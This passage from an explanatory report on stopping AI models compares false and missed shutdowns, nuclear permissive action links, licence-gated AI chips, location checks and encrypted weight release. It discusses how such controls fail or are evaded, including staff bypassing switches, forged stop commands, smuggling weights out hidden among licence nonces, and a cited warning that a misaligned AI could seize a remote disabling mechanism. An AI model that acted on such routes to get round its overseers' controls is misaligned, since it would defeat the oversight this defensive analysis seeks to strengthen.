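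More time can reduce both errors, which is why Feaver favours reforms that give a president longer to assess a warning, provided they do not leave the weapons unusable in a crisis. An AI company can gain time by imposing a partial restriction. In one scenario, O'Brien and colleagues describe a developer that cuts the number of requests most customers can send per hour while it investigates, but exempts emergency services and energy companies that use the model in narrow ways. A mistaken restriction does less damage than a mistaken shutdown, so the company can act on weaker evidence. However, a partial restriction would be a poor substitute for a shutdown if the model could do great harm with a few requests.

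False stops can also cause missed ones. Ye warns that frequent spurious trips make operators trust a safety system less, so they may bypass it temporarily or permanently. Each trip also forces people to investigate and restart the plant, which creates new chances for mistakes. Lundteigen and Rausand add that starting up can be hazardous, and that some false activations are themselves dangerous, such as an airbag inflating while someone is driving.

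Feaver describes a related problem in nuclear command, the "paradox of control". The more tightly superiors restrict their subordinates, the stronger the subordinates' incentive to create workarounds that their superiors may not know about or fully understand. At an AI company, staff might disconnect a switch that keeps halting their work, or build an unofficial one because the official switch takes too long to use. In both cases, managers would be relying on a shutdown process that no longer matches their plans.

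### Comparing the costs

A designer can compare switches by estimating the average loss per year from both errors:

**Expected yearly loss = (emergencies per year × chance of a missed stop × its cost) + (false stops per year × their cost)**

This example compares two designs using invented figures. Design A has few stop buttons and design B has more, so B misses fewer emergencies but stops by mistake more often. An emergency occurs on average once every twenty years, or 0.05 times a year, and each false stop costs $200 million.

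| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a missed stop | 1% | 0.1% |
| False stops per year | 0.2 | 1 |
| Yearly loss from false stops | $40 million | $200 million |
| Yearly loss from missed stops at $100 billion each | $50 million | $5 million |
| **Total at $100 billion per missed stop** | **$90 million** | **$205 million** |
| **Total at $10 trillion per missed stop** | **$5.04 billion** | **$0.7 billion** |

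If a missed stop costs $100 billion, A is better because B's extra buttons save $45 million a year in missed stops but cost $160 million a year in false ones. If a missed stop costs $10 trillion, B is better by more than $4 billion a year. The designs break even at about $356 billion per missed stop. The frequency of emergencies matters just as much. Even at $100 billion per missed stop, B would be better if emergencies came more often than about once every five and a half years.

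Companies have little experience from which to estimate these quantities for AI. Two engineers who agreed about the reliability of the switches could still choose different designs because one feared a much larger disaster. The calculation at least lets them see where they disagree. It also supports Feaver's point about nuclear command that no single solution is optimal and the right balance changes with technology and circumstances. For example, a switch that was adequate for one model may be too hard to trigger when used on a more capable successor.

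The choice also depends on who pays. Suppose that a missed stop would do $10 trillion of damage, but the company could lose no more than $50 billion before going bankrupt. The company's expected loss is $65 million a year with design A and about $203 million with B, so it would save money by choosing A. But the total expected loss for everyone is about seven times as high with A as with B. This is a reason not to leave the design to the company alone. O'Brien and colleagues also expect cost and competition to discourage shutdowns, and suggest countering this with regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives.

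Bypassing the buttons can undo B's advantage. In the $10 trillion case, if staff tired of yearly false stops disconnected B's buttons for a little over three days a year, B would be no better than A. The company would need to log every bypass and limit its length, or the calculation would not reflect how the switch was actually used.

### Emergency buttons in practice

Data centres have long had emergency power-off buttons for fires, floods and electrocution, and these buttons are easy to press. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room where the button at any exit cuts the power to everything. TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* says accidental presses have historically been a major cause of data centre outages, usually because someone mistook the button for a door release.

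It is harder to tell how often false stops happen. In a 2010 survey, Ponemon Institute's *Data Center Outages*, 51 percent of respondents named "accidental EPO/human error" as a cause of unplanned outages. EC&M's *Ponemon Survey Finds Data Center Outages Still an Issue* gives 48 percent for the survey's 2013 repeat. This category combines accidental use of the emergency power-off (EPO) button with every other human mistake, so the surveys do not measure the rate of false stops. They also predate today's large AI installations.

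One false stop occurred at the control centre of the New York subway on the evening of 29 August 2021. Investigators concluded that someone had pressed an emergency power-off button on a power distribution unit, probably by accident, because a plastic guard was missing. Newsday reported that the outage stranded more than 600 riders on 80 trains, about half the trains in operation. Many riders climbed down onto the tracks, and emergency crews had to search the tunnels before service could resume.

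Restoring the power took much longer than cutting it. Mass Transit's *MTA's Aug. 29 power outage attributed to human error* reports that the equipment lost power at 9:06 pm, staff reset the breakers at 10:30, and all systems were back to normal at 11:15. One of the two engineering firms that investigated blamed the delay on poorly organised maintenance and the lack of a system for monitoring power distribution. Better monitoring would have shortened the outage, which a plastic guard could have prevented.

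Faster recovery also makes a sensitive switch more affordable. By rehearsing restarts and saving work regularly, the company in the earlier example might cut the cost of a false stop from $200 million to $40 million. Design B, with its extra buttons, would then lose $45 million a year, compared with $58 million for design A, even if each missed stop cost only $100 billion.

These accidents also show that the buttons work, since one press cut the power to everything connected to the unit. Cutting the grid supply is less dependable. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost grid power but kept running on backup power.

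A false stop can lead to injuries. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that a Microsoft outage in November 2026 blocked chlorine alerts at a German theme park hotel, and 15 guests were injured. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft 365 outage leads to chlorine gas poisoning of 15 hotel guests* says that the hotel's warnings went out by email. The outage affected an office service and involved no AI shutdown, but customers may come to rely on an AI model for safety in the same way, perhaps without the developer's knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a widely used model could cause deaths in some industries, and advise developers to agree on fallback systems with such customers beforehand. Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident.

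In April 2007, a contractor deliberately shut down computers at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's electricity grid. UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007) reports that the contractor, who was upset with his employer, broke a glass cover and pressed the emergency power-off button. According to Data Center Knowledge, the employer had warned several days earlier that he should not be allowed in. A cover that prevents accidental presses does little to stop someone who intends to press the button.

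Accounts of the damage differ. California ISO (2007) said that the power cut affected computers handling market data but not grid operations, and that all were working again by 6 am. According to a police officer cited by UPI, the operator could not communicate with the electricity market for about two hours, which left the grid vulnerable to shortages. No blackout followed, and the operator credited built-in redundancy with keeping a single action from affecting the grid.

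### The Triton intrusion

An intrusion at the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia in 2017 involved both errors. Hackers placed malware, later named Triton, on the refinery's emergency shutdown system. A US indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, accuses an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute of taking part. The prosecutors allege that the conspirators designed the malware to keep the safety system from working while everything appeared normal, which would have caused a missed stop. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut down part of the plant twice, both times a false stop.

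The first false stop came in June. E&E News reports that specialists from the manufacturer examined the equipment, found nothing very unusual and treated the stop as a malfunction. The plant restarted. On 4 August the safety system tripped again, although the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual. This time investigators found the malware, and the plant stayed shut for more than a week.

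Those two shutdowns probably prevented something worse. An investigator told E&E News that the worst case could have included explosions and a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide. The hackers apparently had not meant to trigger the safety system and were keeping their access until the right moment. Their mistake exposed them because the safety equipment stopped the plant when the equipment itself developed a fault. If it had been built to keep the plant running through such faults, there would have been fewer false stops, but the sabotage might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system.

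Analysts told E&E News that the June inspection was a missed opportunity to find the hackers. An AI company would also be tempted to cut short its investigation of an unexplained stop, because the model would be offline during the investigation. It would do better to treat the stop as possible evidence of an intrusion and check the stop path before restarting, even if most investigations find only a worn-out part.

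### False stops as a weapon

The usual formulas for false stops describe accidents. In Lundteigen and Rausand's model, false stops are random events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If a company has three sites that each average one false stop a year, this means all three will stop on the same day about once in 130,000 years. An attacker who controls the stop command could halt all three in an afternoon.

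Attackers can also choose when to cause a false stop. An average cost makes sense for random faults, which are as likely on a quiet Sunday as during a crisis, but an attacker would wait until a false stop did the most damage. For example, if a company used an AI model to detect intruders on its network, a thief could stop the model just before breaking in. The $200 million in the earlier example might then be far too low.

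How often attacks happen also depends on what others could gain from a stop. A competitor could gain customers from an outage, and an extortionist could demand money for not causing one. A government with the power to order shutdowns might misuse it. As more people depend on a model, a false stop does more harm and becomes more attractive to attackers, so the company cannot estimate the rate of false stops separately from the harm they do.

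A threat alone can force an evacuation. About twelve hours after the California contractor cut the power, he emailed a threat to the grid operator, which evacuated about 500 people from its headquarters and moved grid operations to a second control centre within minutes. If an AI company's only stop buttons were in one building, a similar threat could leave them unattended. A second staffed stop point elsewhere would let the company evacuate the building and still be able to halt the model.

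An attacker could cause several unexplained stops in the hope that staff will disconnect the switch, as operators sometimes do with an unreliable safety system. The attacker could then cause the emergency that the switch was meant to handle. Nothing suggests that the Triton hackers planned their two false stops for this purpose, but the response to the first one shows how easily engineers can mistake an intrusion for a faulty part.

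Deliberate attacks also raise the chance of a missed stop, because an attacker can cause an emergency and block the stop at the same time. Suppose that in one emergency out of ten, an intruder has disabled every button beforehand. The chance of a missed stop rises from 1 percent to 10.9 percent with design A, and from 0.1 percent to 10.1 percent with design B. B's additional buttons, which made it ten times as reliable against random faults, now make almost no difference. The company would gain more from a stop route that the same intruder could not reach, such as a manual breaker with no network connection.

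The risk of a false stop depends heavily on the system's least protected trigger. Only people who can get into a guarded room can press a covered button there, but anyone who can forge a remote command can trigger a stop. The company can make forgery harder by requiring a code with the command, but the person sending it in an emergency must then have the code.

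## Permissive action links and chips that need a licence to run

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher authority. Since the early 1960s, nuclear weapons engineers have had to make sure that the right person has the code in an emergency and that nobody else does. Some researchers want to build a similar lock into AI chips, so that a chip works only while someone with authority permits it. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an AI model may run for months, so the chip's lock has to control it throughout that time.

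### Weapons on foreign runways

The first PALs were a response to worries about American nuclear weapons stationed in Europe. A US inspection team found planes in Germany and Turkey ready for take-off, with working nuclear weapons on board and foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked the sentry at the German airfield how he would stop a pilot who decided to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a physicist on the team, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

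The US military resisted the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and they put readiness first. Engineers had called the device a "Prescribed Action Link" but changed "Prescribed" to "Permissive", which sounded less restrictive, in the hope of winning the military over. According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for the locks were under way.

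Kennedy approved the locks on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). The order covered all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. An attached memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four possible aims, each technically harder than the last:

1. Restrain a single deranged person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
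3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought the available equipment would protect against deranged individuals and deter troops from acting without orders. The fourth aim required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one yet. Kennedy chose the broadest of five programmes. In his memo, Wiesner estimated that it would cost $23.4 million and be completed in August 1964.

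The memo also addressed commanders' fear that a locked weapon would be useless in a war. Any level of command could hold the code, and in an emergency a headquarters could release it to the American custodian in the field. The weapons would then be as ready to use as they had been before the locks were fitted, but also as loosely controlled.

Installing PALs took much longer than Washington's enthusiasm suggested. In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* put the programme ahead of other work. Yet in 1974, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, the US defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PAL. The military took two more years to finish installing them.

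### What the lock does

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes permissive action links (PALs) as devices that block a weapon's prearming circuits until they receive a coded input. They make authorised use possible and delay anyone else who tries to set off the weapon.

The earliest locks had three- or four-digit combinations. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, so a thief who tried one every ten seconds would find the right one within 28 hours. Later models accept six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers also buried the lock deep inside the weapon so that it would be hard to wire around. In the most advanced models, an attempt to bypass the lock leaves the weapon inoperable until the factory rebuilds it. The exact mechanisms remain secret.

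A permissive action link (PAL) prevents a weapon from being used without authorization, but it cannot stop a detonation already under way. Soldiers can relock some weapons before use. The Defense Department's manual lists a separate feature, command disablement, which lets someone disable critical parts of a warhead. Command disablement resembles an ordinary AI kill switch because both work only if someone sends a signal and it arrives.

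A weapon with a PAL stays locked if the code fails to arrive from headquarters, as Wiesner acknowledged. This was a serious problem for submarines, which are hard to reach by radio, and for decades the US Navy left PALs off its weapons at sea. It relied instead on launch procedures that required several keys and most of the crew. An air-gapped data centre has a similar problem if its chips depend on messages from outside.

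### Eight zeros

A code protects a weapon only if its users keep it secret. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman nuclear missile launch officer, alleged in 2004 that the US Air Force had set the unlocking code in its launch centres to eight zeros. This lock was in the launch equipment, not in the warhead, but it served the same purpose as a permissive action link. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon denied the story to Congress.

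Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 edition specified that the code switches would normally be set to 00000000, and the launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. Blair also quoted the official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977, which describes a project to remove the enabling code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order. That project would have been pointless if crews had already needed a code from outside. The documents support Blair's account much better than the denial.

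Blair said the codes were zeros because the Air Force worried more about delaying a launch than about an unauthorised one. It introduced real codes only when it wanted to save money on crews. With fewer officers, each would have to serve more shifts, so the Air Force decided to let one of the two on duty sleep. It then needed a technical safeguard to replace the sleeping officer's attention.

An AI company that feared outages more than misuse could weaken a chip lock in the same way, for example by keeping the means of issuing permission beside the machines that need it. An inspector would have to check who can issue permission as well as whether the chips have a lock.

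### Permission that expires

A lock that controls only the start of a computation does little to stop a model that is already running. If staff loaded a model with a valid code in January, it could still be running in June, even if the authority that issued the code withdrew its approval in February. The AI counterpart of a PAL must therefore grant permission that expires.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes two ways of using chips to enforce rules. The first is a shared "start switch", which the paper compares to the permissive action links (PALs) on nuclear weapons. Chips would begin a large training run, or another risky job, only after all the required parties had signed it cryptographically. The second is a licence held on the chip itself. A regulator would renew the licence periodically, the chip maker could administer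 it, and the chip would stop or slow down if it expired.

Sastry and colleagues called these mechanisms highly speculative. They warned that criminals, or a misaligned AI system, could take over a remote disabling mechanism and use it against computing infrastructure. They thought the controls might be justified only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high, and only for a narrow set of uses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a similar 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for chips that need an "operating license".

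A lapsing licence works like a dead man's switch, which acts when a person fails to do something. An overseer can stop the chips without reaching them, by declining to renew the licence. An intruder who cuts the data centre's connection to block a stop command would therefore cause a stop. But an accidental break in the connection has the same effect, so the licence prevents some missed stops but causes more false ones.

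A company could apply the principle to its own data centre without new chips. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a post on an AI safety forum, suggests powering a group of AI chips through a switch with a mechanical timer, which cuts the power unless someone resets it. This suits a data centre whose staff want the safeguard. An operator who did not want it could wire around the switch, so chips in less trustworthy hands would need the lock inside them.

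### Petrie's security blocks

The most detailed public design for such a lock comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie chose a lapsing licence because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip whose location is unknown, especially if its holder has shielded it and kept it off the internet. The design scatters thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as part of the chip's addition or the routing of its data, and goes through these steps:

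1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it will use only once, and the chip's owner passes it to the authority that issues licences.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs the nonce with a secret key. The signed message is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a matching public key built into its circuits. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
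5. The block subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence, because each licence is valid for only one random number. With 128 random bits, the chance of a repeat is negligible even after trillions of licences. The public key can check signatures but not create them, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret that would unlock it.

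Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. The large number of blocks is the main defence against physical attack, because an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control.

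The allowance measures computation, not time, so a licence that covers one day at full speed would last ten days on a chip running at a tenth of its capacity. An issuer could limit how much work a chip does after it is refused a new licence, but could not set the exact hour at which the chip halts. An idle chip that kept collecting licences would also build up a reserve, so the issuer would need to know each chip's balance or the designer would have to cap it.

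The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers on, so the chip needs a new licence after even a brief power cut. An automatic restart after a shutdown would therefore fail unless the issuer approved it. However, a data centre that lost both its power and its outside connection could not resume work when only the power came back.

### How long a licence should last

A short licence lets an overseer stop chips sooner, but leaves less time to repair the issuing service when it breaks down. The chip cannot distinguish an issuer that has refused to renew from one that is unreachable.

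The table shows how long chips would keep running after the last renewal service stopped, whether deliberately or by accident. The figures are for chips that run at full speed and top up their allowance whenever half of it is gone.

| Full licence | Top-up every | All chips run for at least | All chips stop within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 12 hours | 1 day |
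| 1 week | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 1 week |
| 30 days | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |

If the licence issuer had an outage of several hours, like Facebook's in 2021, every chip with an hourly licence would stop, even if the chips, their buildings and their power supply were all in good order. Chips with a daily licence would keep running. If several AI companies depended on the same issuer, one outage could stop all their models at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

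An example with invented figures shows how to choose between the hourly and daily licences. Suppose the issuer has two outages a year longer than half an hour, but only one every twenty years longer than twelve hours. If each false stop costs a company $200 million, the hourly licence costs it $400 million a year and the daily licence $10 million. For the extra $390 million a year, the hourly licence would stop a dangerous model after 45 minutes on average instead of 18 hours.

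If one emergency occurs every twenty years and the licence is the only way to stop the model, an hourly licence is worth its cost when the model does more than about $450 million of harm per hour. If other switches work in 99 out of 100 emergencies, the licence is needed in only one, and the threshold rises to about $45 billion per hour. The more dependable the other switches are, the longer each licence can last.

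An overseer who controls the power can also stop chips quickly even when their licences are long. Cutting the power resets every allowance to zero, and refusing new licences keeps the chips from working again. A weekly licence could then serve as a backstop for sites that the overseer cannot reach. The issuer could switch to shorter licences when signs of danger appear, but chips would first use up their existing allowance.

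*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND proposal in which chips fall back to 1 percent of normal performance when a licence expires. This would soften the effect of an outage, since a hospital that depended on the chips might keep a few urgent services going. But a model on 100,000 slowed chips could still do as much work as one on 1,000 normal chips, which could be enough to cause serious harm. An overseer who needed a complete halt would have to use another method.

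Shorter licences could also make weights easier to steal, because chips must send data out more often to renew them. Petrie estimates that sending the nonces requires about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data and notes that this may worry operators of air-gapped data centres. If each of 100,000 chips sends that much, one round of requests comes to a gigabyte. A thief could try to hide encrypted pieces of the weights among the nonces, since both look like random numbers. At two rounds a day, sending out two terabytes of weights would take at least 1,000 days. With hourly licences renewed every 30 minutes, it could take about 42 days. A real theft would be slower, because the chips would still have to send genuine nonces to the issuer or their licences would soon expire.

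One of Petrie's alternative blocks could reduce this risk. It uses a serial number and a counter instead of a random number, so an issuer that kept its own count could work out the next nonce in advance. The data centre could then receive licences over a one-way link without sending anything out. The block has to record each licence permanently, which takes nearly 2,000 bits of memory for daily licences over five years. Half-hourly licences would take almost 90,000 bits, which is another reason to prefer longer licences at closed sites.

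### Stolen keys, lost keys and broken connections

The licence system moves much of the security problem from the chips to the issuer. Petrie examines three ways the issuer's side could fail.

If an attacker steals the signing key, they can produce unlimited licences, and the overseer can no longer stop the chips by refusing to renew. Petrie recommends storing the key in dedicated tamper-resistant devices behind strong physical barriers and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use it. Separate keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage, which matters because the public key is part of the circuit and the issuer cannot replace it on chips already in use. A stolen key could therefore remain valid for as long as those chips last.

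If every copy of the key were destroyed, nobody could issue another licence, and the chips would stop permanently after using up their allowances. A company can usually recover from an ordinary false stop within hours, but here it would have to replace its hardware. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups of the key in different places. Each backup gives thieves another target, so the issuer has to balance the risk of loss against the risk of theft, as a company does with backups of its weights.

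A broken connection is the least serious of the three failures if the licences last long enough. Petrie suggests a period such as several days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as backups. An issuer should rehearse using these backups, because an untested courier service might not deliver a new licence before the old one expires.

Faults in the blocks could also stop chips that have valid permission. Petrie thinks chip designers can manage this with the methods they already use for other components. A chip could contain several kinds of block, using different kinds of cryptography or none, to protect against a secret weakness in one design. This makes the lock harder to defeat, but each added kind must also work for the chip to run.

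### A locked chip and a stolen model

A permissive action link (PAL) is built into the nuclear weapon it protects, so someone who steals the weapon still needs the code to use it. A chip licence protects against chip theft in a similar way, because stolen chips stop working when their allowance runs out. But someone who copies model weights leaves the licensed chips behind in the data centre and can run the model on any chip that doesn't need a licence.

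Sastry and colleagues identify a significant weakness in the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Knowing how a nuclear weapon works is often not enough to build one, since the builder still needs scarce materials. Model weights have no such safeguard, because anyone who obtains them can skip the costly training. A commenter on *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* likewise notes that physical switches work only while the model stays on machines that have them.

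Replacing the world's unlocked chips would take a long time. Luke Emberson and David Owen, whose work Petrie cites, found that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips was doubling every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a lock from a certain date, the older chips would provide less than 4 percent of the total four years later. That would make it hard to train a leading model without a licence, but a stolen two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of ten chips with 200 gigabytes each. A small fraction of the old stock would be enough to run many copies.

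Chip licences therefore do more to control large-scale training and deployment than to contain stolen weights. A developer may need tens of thousands of chips to serve its model to customers, and an overseer could halt those chips by withholding licences. The developer would still need strong protection for the weights, including encryption that makes a copied file useless without a key.

A chip's licence covers everything that runs on it, so withholding the licence can halt other customers' work. Petrie suggests that later versions could permit only particular weights or approved jobs. An overseer could then withdraw permission from one model, and stolen weights would not run on locked chips, though they could still run on unlocked ones. The issuer would need to identify the weights reliably, even if a thief tried to disguise them with small changes.

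### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA, whose cooperation any such scheme would probably need, opposes building kill switches into chips. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports that the company argued against them in August 2025 after a Chinese regulator summoned it. NVIDIA had a commercial reason to reassure foreign customers, but its security arguments still need to be answered.

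NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile governments. The company's chips are in medical scanners, air traffic systems and self-driving cars as well as AI data centres, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could do widespread damage. NVIDIA compares such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It prefers optional software that customers install and control.

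NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but let the government read them using stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and NVIDIA argues that the government's built-in access also destroyed users' trust.

The Clipper Chip shows the danger of central keys, because a stolen key could expose private messages. A lapsing licence, however, does not need to give anyone access to data. Someone who stole the licence key could run chips without permission, and an attacker could disable chips by destroying the key or blocking renewals. Those would be serious failures, but they would not reveal a customer's secrets unless the blocks had an additional flaw. Preventing data theft through the blocks is an explicit goal of Petrie's design.

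NVIDIA's objection to a single point of failure applies more strongly to the licence issuer than to the chip. Petrie's design has thousands of blocks, so no single fault inside the chip would unlock it. But all the blocks could depend on one issuer with one key, and an attack on that issuer could affect chips around the world. Splitting control of the key among several parties would reduce this danger, but renewal would then depend on more people.

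Supporters of hardware controls also point out that manufacturers already restrict chips remotely. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) notes that hardware companies lock and unlock particular features this way, even in powerful data centre processors. Ansari mentions Intel On Demand, a commercial product that controls access to chip features. These products show that the basic technique works and that some customers accept it, but not that it could withstand a government trying to break it, since a government is a much stronger opponent than a customer who unlocks a paid feature illegally.

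How much of NVIDIA's objection applies would depend on the scope of the mandate. A rule limited to large groups of AI data centre chips could exempt scanners, games consoles and cars, consistent with the narrow use that Sastry and colleagues recommend. Publishing the design would also address the complaint about secret controls, but it would not satisfy buyers who object to needing a foreign authority's permission to use equipment they own. Ansari considers that political objection a bigger obstacle to remote disabling than the technical ones.

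### The hardware and the law in late 2026

No AI chip on the market contains Petrie's blocks. In April 2026, Ansari classed built-in off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the controls would take another four years to spread widely. If companies started in January 2027, they would become common between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

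Petrie has also proposed a less secure licence that could arrive sooner because it relies on firmware and the security hardware already present in chips. A sophisticated attacker might defeat this version at a single weak point, whereas the newer design forces them to attack thousands of blocks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise concludes that on-chip controls would probably need better protection against tampering. For the near term, it emphasises inspections and other physical access to data centres, which governments could begin without new chips.

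The main chip-security proposal in the US Congress concerns smuggling to China, not emergency shutdown. MeriTalk reported that Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require, within six months of becoming law, a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Exporters would also have to report chips that had gone astray or showed signs of tampering. The current draft allows verification through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

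In the signalling method, a trusted server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the answer takes. If the answer arrives within one millisecond, the chip can be no more than 150 kilometres away, because light could not travel further and back in that time. Researchers cited by Ansari estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

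Regular location checks would provide part of what an expiring licence needs, because chips would already be exchanging signed messages with an outside authority. The chip would also have to stop working if a check failed. Ansari describes a proposal called region locking, which would disable a chip that could not verify its location. If lawmakers added that rule, a lost connection could stop legitimate chips, and choosing how often to check would involve the same trade-off as choosing how long a licence lasts.

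PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* explains that, under the bill, the Commerce Department would assess additional security mechanisms and could require them within two years of that assessment. Those mechanisms could go beyond verifying a chip's location, but the location requirement would not by itself give anyone the power to turn the chip off.

Even this limited bill has met objections like those to kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give attackers a new way into chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already transmit data about temperature and power use. It also criticises the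 industry for demanding proof at global scale before any requirement takes effect while opposing the deployment that would supply that proof.

Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately accepted that the tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America, Foster said the company never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's remark was about location checks, so it is not evidence that NVIDIA thinks a secure off-switch is feasible.

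Congress may soon pass the location requirement. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed the Chip Security Act among three measures that Senate leaders planned to add to the annual defence bill. The other two, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of AI chips and of the equipment for making them. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching three chip bills to the defence package. These are probably the same three. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so American AI chips may need location verification several years before any of them needs a licence to run.

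## Decryption keys and the fate of the weights

Encryption can protect copied weights, which a chip licence cannot do. If a developer stores its weights only in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only to machines it has checked, a copied file is useless on its own. The developer can also withhold the key to stop new copies of the model from starting. Encryption could therefore help with both theft and shutdown, but only if the developer also controls the key and the decrypted weights once they are on a machine.

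### From encrypted file to running model

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how to run a model this way. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out a similar sequence, which ends when the model starts answering requests. A developer that wanted permission to expire would have to add the last step below.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts the file in storage, which can be ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key.
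2. The data centre operator starts a machine with software that the developer has approved.
3. The key service sends the machine a nonce. The machine returns signed measurements of its processor, AI chips and software, tied to that nonce so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
4. The service compares the measurements with its approved list and refuses the request if anything differs.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only this machine can open it, and sends it.
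6. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts work.
7. Before its permitted time runs out, the machine repeats the check. If the service refuses or doesn't answer, the machine erases the key and the decrypted weights.

Most systems use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key, which stays inside the key service, encrypts the data key. A typical key is 32 bytes, so it is much easier to guard or destroy than two terabytes of weights.

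Where the key service runs affects both theft and shutdown. A cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could change its rules and get the weights. Running the service on the developer's own machines avoids that risk, but the developer must build it securely and protect its connection to the data centre. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the service to run inside the protected hardware, so that the key never leaves that hardware.

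Under that last arrangement, a shutdown could effectively delete the model. Some protected hardware has no permanent storage, so the service may have to keep the key in the memory of a machine that never switches off. If that machine held the only copy of the key, an overseer who cut its power would make every encrypted copy of the model unreadable. To prevent this, the developer would need a second protected machine with the same key and a separate power supply.

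For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. This gives thieves fewer chances to request the key, and it prevents an automatic restart from undoing a shutdown. But a server that crashes for an ordinary reason must also wait for someone to connect the service. Short time limits on a machine's permission make the service harder to keep offline, since a machine that renews its permission every hour needs the service 24 times a day.

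Strict checks can cause false stops too. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for the system to withhold the key if the measurements do not match the approved values. An urgent security update changes the measurements, so the updated machines cannot load the model until someone approves the new values. The developer must also remove old approvals promptly. Otherwise, an attacker could start a retired software version with a known flaw, receive the key and use the flaw to steal the weights.

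### Refusing, clearing and destroying

Refusing the next key doesn't stop a model that is already running. Amazon Web Services' *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* explains that a disabled master key stops working almost immediately, but data keys already released are unaffected until a program needs the master key again. Suppose a developer has set no time limit and its server groups restart at random, once every 30 days on average. About 79 percent of the groups would still be running the model a week after the refusal, and about 37 percent after 30 days.

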